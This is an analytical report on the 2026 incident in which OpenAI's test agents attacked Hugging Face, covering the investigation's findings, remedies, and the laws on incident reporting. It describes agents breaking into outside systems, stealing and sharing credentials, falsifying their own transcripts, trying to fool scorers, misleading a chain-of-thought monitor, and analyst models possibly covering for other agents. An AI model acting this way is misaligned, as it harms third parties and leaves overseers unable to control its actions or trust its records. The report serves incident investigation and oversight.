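According to the first public account, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI's technical report gives largely the same explanation, describing agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues concluded instead, to Cotra's surprise, that the agents were mainly trying to learn how they were being scored.

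Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and took it to mean that a scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped Hugging Face had records of other ExploitGym runs that could reveal how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. About 700 of the agents attacked a company, largely to get around a check that was not in place.

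This conclusion rests partly on what the agents wrote, which may mislead, and on other AI agents that read most of the transcripts and were often unreliable. But the agents' behaviour also supports it. Agents that had seen a flag obtained by the shortcut called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would notice, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flags. An agent that wanted the answers would have had no reason to avoid them, so by Bayes' rule this behaviour is evidence against that explanation.

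Both motives may still have been present. Early on, some agents asked the board for public material about the tests that was stored on Hugging Face. There were also hundreds of agents, and they need not all have had the same motive.

The choice of remedy depends on which motive dominated. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI should make sure that no solutions are available online. That would have achieved little in July, when the agents could already generate the flags. If they wanted to fool the scorer, there are several other options, each with a drawback:

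- OpenAI could make the flags impossible to work out, for instance by generating them at random. Agents with impossible tasks would still have a reason to look for another trick.
- It could tell agents exactly how it scores them. They would then have had no reason to search Hugging Face for clues, but they might simply have handed in the flags.
- It could let agents report that a task is impossible, and give them credit when they are right. This deals with the reason they were looking for tricks, but might also teach them to give up on tasks that are merely hard.

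One of Anthropic's incidents suggests the last option is worth trying. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer finish, and tried to abort the task. The abort command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried to give up seven more times, and during the run it broke into a third party's computer. A working exit might well have prevented this, although a single run is weak evidence.

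Cutting the test off from the internet would protect outsiders regardless of why the agents acted as they did. When investigators can't decide between two explanations, a remedy that would work if either were true is usually a better first step than arguing further about motives.

### When is a lesson general?

OpenAI drew its four elements from a study of July, so they naturally fit July. With a few elements and some freedom in defining them, an investigator could explain almost any single event. By a stricter criterion, a lesson is general if it predicts behaviour in cases that nobody used to find it. Machine learning researchers similarly test a model on data they kept out of its training. Ideally, investigators would write the prediction down before looking at the new case, because hindsight can otherwise affect this test too.

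Three lessons from the summer of 2026 can be checked roughly in this way.

**Agents with impossible tasks go out of bounds.** The British incident supports this. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had mistakenly given the models tasks with no apparent solution, and that the institute thought this had pushed them towards more transgressive approaches. But some models hardly ever attacked an outsider in the 100 invented challenges, which also began with failed attempts. An impossible task seems to bring out a tendency that some models have and others mostly lack.

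**Agents can attack without other agents drawing them in.** Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved a single agent working alone, and those agents still broke into real systems. Messages between agents probably do explain why so many of them attacked the same company in July. Agents have also improvised cooperation elsewhere. iTnews reported that in a separate run of the British test, a Mythos 5 agent left its own GitHub login in a public place for other agents to use, and later wrote instructions for how they should coordinate. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's model, so OpenAI's messaging tool can't have taught it to do that.

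When researchers told Mythos 5 that its target was real, it kept attacking. Anthropic's July explanation, that agents attack because they think the target is fictional, failed this test.

All of these cases come from cybersecurity tests with some safeguards turned off. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that their findings may not apply to other kinds of work. We could be much more confident in a lesson that also predicted, for example, what agents do when they can't balance a set of accounts.

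The same criterion helps to sort OpenAI's remedies. The table runs from the narrowest to the most general:

| OpenAI's remedy | What it should stop | What other cases suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the known flaws in the software store and remove the shared password | The particular routes that agents had used | Agents found a new route within days of the first repairs |
| Train agents to resist messages from unverified sources | Agents adopting other agents' goals | It would have made no difference to Anthropic's lone agents |
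| Monitor chains of thought wherever agents use tools | Misbehaviour that agents describe openly | A similar monitor at Anthropic would have missed the PyPI incident |
| Keep high-risk tests off the internet with two independent barriers | Attacks on outsiders during tests, whatever the motive | Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented its own four incidents |
| Reward honesty and discourage rule-breaking throughout training | The tendency to misbehave, in tests and in ordinary use | Anthropic's extra training reduced biased reasoning on a held-back test |

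OpenAI's agents were usually explicit about their cheating, so a monitor that read their reasoning had a good chance of catching them. Mythos 5 instead kept writing that its environment was simulated, and, most worryingly, Anthropic found that this reasoning misled its monitor too. A monitor that also checked an agent's actions against a list of permitted systems would be harder to mislead. Anthropic's blocking monitors, which can stop an action as it happens, did reliably catch Mythos 5's behaviour.

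Training applies most widely, but there is still little evidence that it works. A model could also behave better on a test because it has learned to recognise tests. The evidence for isolation is stronger, but isolation protects people only while a model is being tested. Customers want agents that can use the internet, so developers will eventually have to rely on the model's conduct and on limits that apply while it works.

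Narrow patches are worth making even before anyone establishes why the agents attacked. OpenAI worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws in the software store and check the repairs, which should help any other company that uses the same software.

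## Who investigates, and with what access

Much of what outsiders know about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face comes from three people who spent six days in OpenAI's offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them and decided what they could see. As Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* pointed out, no law required OpenAI to let anyone in or to publish as much detail as it did.

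### What OpenAI agreed to

The two sides settled the terms on July 29. The investigators would answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, which was reasonable, though the answer could take some blame off the company. The nature of the test did contribute, since its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way.

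OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13. It began when an agent first gained administrator access to the software store and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These dates left out the messages that agents exchanged in May and their break-in at OpenAI's own systems, which went on after July 13. Nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The investigators also agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned remedies. They could not look into how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

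METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, which it needed to get through the transcripts. It can afford to refuse fees. In August, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. But it still needs a company's permission to investigate.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

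### What the extra visits found

The original plan was for two days. On the first visit the investigators began with about 80 transcripts and got 200 more after asking for broader data. They received the full contents of the message board late on the last day. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which was a sensible way to study it but was likely to miss other things the agents were doing.

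On the second visit, Wijk and colleagues tried to trace a random sample of messages from the board to the agents that had written them. Most of those agents weren't in the set of transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it ran a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates. The investigators then traced 93 of 100 random messages to a particular action, and nearly all the rest to some agent in the set.

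The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, its report would have omitted one of the most important findings. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back and confirming that its data were incomplete, but an inquiry shouldn't depend on the company's willingness to do so.

Even a limited outside inquiry added facts that the company's review had left out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's 37-page report did not include the prompt the company had given the agents. The outside report describes the instructions, which told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. This makes it much harder to argue that the agents misunderstood what was allowed.

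### Evidence that agents can change

Investigators of AI failures have to consider that the agent may have falsified its own transcript, a problem that air crash investigators don't have with flight recorders. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of falsified entries in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The agent appeared to run one command while running another, or the transcript showed a result that the command had not produced.

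All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique. That is only partly reassuring, because obvious cases are the easiest to find, and the automated search missed some falsification that the investigators already knew about. Their best argument against more serious falsification is that the agents developed the technique gradually and shared each improvement on the board, so serious falsification should have left some moderately severe cases behind, and the investigators found none.

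The argument is weaker for the days after July 13. By July 19, agents had administrator access to the machines running the software store, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until July 20, so agents could have changed or deleted messages before then. The investigators saw attempts to do this earlier in the month, all apparently unsuccessful, but they had no transcripts from the week when tampering would have been easiest. The dates OpenAI chose therefore also limited how well anyone could check the evidence from those dates.

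Having two records of the same events helped most. A message on the board should match an action in some agent's transcript, and an agent would have to alter both to hide what it had done. The chain of thought was a further check, since agents that falsified their actions still wrote openly about doing so. They were trying to fool an automated scorer and for some reason seemed to assume that it wouldn't read their reasoning. Investigators can't count on agents making that assumption next time. In October, METR recommended treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical, which would mean protecting them about as carefully as passwords.

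### An analyst that had taken part

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). If they averaged three million each, which is a guess, one person reading full time would need about a century to finish them. The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, though that model was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack.

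These analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors, though not immediately, and they expect that others remain.

The analysts were also too charitable. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-looking description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

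More alarmingly, the analysts may have lied to protect agents like themselves. Cotra said the team did not believe this had happened but could not confirm it, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Ordinary error and undue sympathy seem much more likely than a cover-up, and either could distort a report without intent to deceive. Still, the method would be least reliable if models really were covering for one another, which is also when it would matter most.

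Using a model from a different developer would help. OpenAI might not want to send its transcripts to a competitor, but investigators could run a model with downloadable weights on OpenAI's own computers. They could also plant cases of misbehaviour in the transcripts and count how many the analyst reports. If it found all 20 planted cases, its miss rate for cases like those would probably be below 14%, because an analyst that missed 14% would find all 20 only about 5% of the time (0.86^20). The planted cases would have to be subtle.

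### Was it independent?

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the inquiry to investigating a plane crash after somebody had destroyed the wreckage. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI had encrypted the research model rather than destroyed it, but this made little difference to the three people who needed to run the model that week. The investigators had also agreed not to ask whether the July incident was part of a wider pattern. Fortune was reporting on another episode, involving a German wiki, that OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose.

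Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI object mainly to investigators having to agree terms with OpenAI at all, and less to the particular terms. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them as saying that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Other critics went further and said that nobody should call the report independent. OpenAI could edit it and still tell the public that outsiders had examined the incident, and the investigators knew that their next invitation might depend on how this investigation went.

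METR concedes part of this in a footnote. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. But they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also think the inquiry set an excellent precedent, because OpenAI was forthcoming and gave them more data when they asked.

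The footnote is a welcome disclosure, but readers can't tell which decisions it refers to. The report did contradict OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked, so it was hardly a whitewash. It is probably best read as an independent answer to questions that OpenAI had approved.

There is some evidence that METR's patience led to broader access. OpenAI had kept its safeguards out of the August inquiry, but in October one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking its internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. The precedent could also limit later investigations, however, because the next company in trouble could offer six days and say that this was good enough for METR.

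### METR's proposal and the Anthropic inquiry

METR published its view of what a proper investigation involves on July 28, one day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. Investigators would ask what agents did and why, whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would address its causes.

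Anthropic came closer to this in September, when it announced that METR would investigate the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems.

| | METR's proposal | OpenAI inquiry | Anthropic inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months, with a narrower report sooner | Six days on site, in three visits | Eight weeks, extendable if both sides agree |
| Transcripts | Complete | About 1,300, nearly all from one week | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
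| Staff | Interviews | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Models | Run every model involved | No access to the main model | Not spelled out in the announcement |
| Training | Search the training data and, ideally, retrain without parts of it | Out of scope | Not spelled out in the announcement |

Anthropic also says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Eight weeks from September would have ended in November, but the investigators may have extended the work or still be negotiating redactions.

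Preparing for the inquiry was enough to uncover the January incident. A company that has to hand over its records to outside investigators may review them more carefully, even if the investigators find nothing themselves.

### A public board without subpoenas

The United States has already tried a public board for computer security. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 under President Biden's 2021 executive order. Its members served part-time and included officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, as well as security experts from private companies. The board could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, and it had no power to punish.

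The board's best-known report, published in April 2024, examined a 2023 breach at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had used a Microsoft signing key to forge account credentials and steal email from senior American officials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. This was harsh criticism from a body that depended on the company's cooperation, but Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate because the government was both a victim and a major customer.

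The board also got Microsoft to correct its published explanation of how the hackers obtained the key. Microsoft had posted this theory in September 2023 and later realised that it had no evidence for an important part of the theory. It changed the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. An AI company's first account of an incident can be wrong in the same way, as Anthropic's was, and a persistent outsider makes it harder for the company to leave the error uncorrected.

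The board had two serious weaknesses. Some of its private-sector members worked for competitors of the companies it might investigate, and its deputy chair, from Google, had to stand aside from the Microsoft review. The board also existed only as long as the executive branch wanted it to. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees, including this board, which was in the middle of investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks. A law establishing the board, like the one behind the NTSB, would probably have made that investigation much harder to end, though subpoena power would not have saved it.

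### A duty to report is not a power to investigate

Reporting laws require a company to tell the authorities that something happened. To find out why, investigators need the power to question people, inspect records and, for AI, run the model. American states have mostly created a duty to report without granting these powers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The report must give the event's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not let the office demand the logs. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and can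 also investigate under other laws, as the suit against OpenAI shows.

The definition is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring it out.

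The July incident killed and injured nobody, and nothing suggests it caused a billion dollars of damage, so deception is the only remaining ground for requiring a report under the country's best-known AI incident law. The agents did falsify transcripts, during a test designed to measure hacking and not deceit. But they were mainly trying to deceive the scorer, and OpenAI could dispute how much catastrophic risk had risen. The law therefore may not clearly have required a report, even though this was the year's best-known AI incident. The public can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

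New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers, which could build some expertise before an incident. Illinois's similar law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028. Although these audits aren't incident investigations, they might reveal that a lab keeps poor records while there is still time to fix them.

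Deadlines like these give a company no reason to discover incidents sooner. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took until July 20 to connect its agents with an attack that had begun on July 11. A lab that monitors its agents badly will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Their providers must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as they establish that the system caused it or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later work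 on the causes, a rule that California's law lacks.

The Act also gives authorities the power to demand documents and data from providers of high-risk systems, and source code under certain conditions. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can require information, evaluate the model itself and appoint independent experts. But most of the duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, because the EU postponed them in July. It is also unclear how far the rules cover a research model that a company never put on the market, like the one that led the July attack.

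### What Congress has proposed

Congress can investigate without passing a law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Senator Josh Hawley had written to OpenAI about a Senate subcommittee investigation into the July incident. Hawley wanted answers to 16 questions by October 1. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on September 30. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas and attract a lot of attention. But they have few people who could interpret a thousand transcripts, and they tend to move on to other subjects.

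Arnold and Llerena want a permanent federal body modelled on the NTSB. It could compel documents and testimony, and bring in outside experts such as METR. To reassure companies, the proposal would allow an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger and limit it to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies didn't face duplicate inquiries. The trigger would need careful drafting, because if Congress copied California's definition, the body might lack authority to investigate an incident like the one that prompted the proposal.

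By early December 2026, Congress had not created such a body. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would establish a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Investigators could conceivably work there, but the bill would also pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligent systems, so a legislator who wanted only the investigators would have to vote for those measures too. A 2025 bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about their models for testing. This access would be for evaluating models rather than explaining incidents. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

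CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* discusses a different approach, a California bill called SB 813, under which independent verification organisations would check developers' safety work. These organisations could supply trained investigators, but they might have to investigate a lab they had recently approved. The same conflict of interest led Congress to separate the NTSB from aviation's regulators.

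### Which design suits which purpose

| Design | Was it predictable? | Were warnings acted on? | Who is responsible? | What should others learn? | If the failure is novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company review | Weak: it has the old documents, but also a reason to call the event unforeseeable | Mixed: it has the evidence, but judges itself | Weak | Strong on technical faults, and fast | More useful at first, since only the company can run the model, but harder to check |
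| Invited outsiders | Mixed: depends on seeing documents from before the event | Weak if the company rules the question out | Weak | Strong on whatever they may study | Much more useful if they can run the model and choose their data |
| Safety board | Mixed: experts can judge, but they know the outcome | Strong | None, by design | Strong, but slow | Weaker until it finds people who know the field |
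| Regulator | Weak: seldom its main question | Strong where a rule applies | Strong | Mixed: often confidential | Weaker, because its rules mostly cover known failures |
| Court | Mixed: often has to decide this, but in hindsight | Strong: can compel testimony | Strong | Weak: one case, often years later | Little change if the kind of harm was foreseeable |

The ratings for a safety board assume it has powers and legal protection like the NTSB's. The Cyber Safety Review Board would score lower on warnings, because a company with something to hide could have declined to answer its questions.

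None of the five designs is good at judging whether a failure was predictable, because everyone involved knows what happened and most of them want a particular answer. Fixing this depends more on procedure than on the choice of institution, since any of the five could give a dated file to a panel that doesn't know the outcome.

The novelty of a failure matters most when investigators want to draw lessons from it, because they may have to replay it on the model. This currently favours the company, which has the model. A safety board with legal access to models could do the same work with less reason to make anyone look good, but it would need researchers whom AI companies also want to hire. Working with groups like METR, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, is probably the quickest way to get them.

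### Several inquiries, one record

No single body should answer all four questions, because staff who expect their words to appear in a lawsuit will tell safety investigators less. Different inquiries can still share one preserved copy of the logs, transcripts and models, as long as they keep their interviews and analysis separate. A court could use the logs to establish what the agents did without seeing what an engineer told the safety investigators in confidence, and it could still question the engineer directly.

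Someone outside the company should be able to verify its copy of the evidence. The company could compute a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit the fingerprints with an outside body on the day it preserves the evidence. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing about the files' contents. They can't show that the files were accurate before that day, so the company has to deposit them early. The company also has to stop the incident, but repairs can destroy evidence, so it should copy what it can before it starts them.

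The July and Anthropic investigations suggest what developers need to keep:

- Complete transcripts, including reasoning, with the time of every action. OpenAI's transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the rest from moments when an agent happened to learn the time.
- A second set of logs on systems that the agents can't reach, even with administrator access to their own environment.
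- The exact models involved, in an isolated environment where investigators can run them.
- The test itself, with its prompts, software and scorer. Without these, a replay may differ from the original in ways nobody notices.
- Training records, including which tasks the model saw and which behaviour earned rewards.
- Every alert from the period, including false alarms, with what staff decided and why. Auditors and courts need this most, and companies have the least reason to write it down.
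- Forecasts and risk assessments from before the event, with their dates.

Keeping these records would be expensive and sometimes risky. A stored copy of a model that has attacked a company is dangerous if stolen, and transcripts may contain customers' private data or working methods of attack. It would be sensible to keep the most detailed records of internal tests and training, where there are few customers, and to restrict who can open them. Company lawyers may still prefer to delete everything early, so a voluntary standard probably won't be enough. California's law requires developers to keep for five years what they redact from their published safety documents, but this requirement doesn't cover raw incident logs.

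Companies have to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. Microsoft never established how the hackers got its signing key, partly because it no longer had logs from when it thought the theft occurred. Anthropic found its January incident in August. At OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to the software store on April 20, and the alert went off on July 19. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the record of that file that same day.
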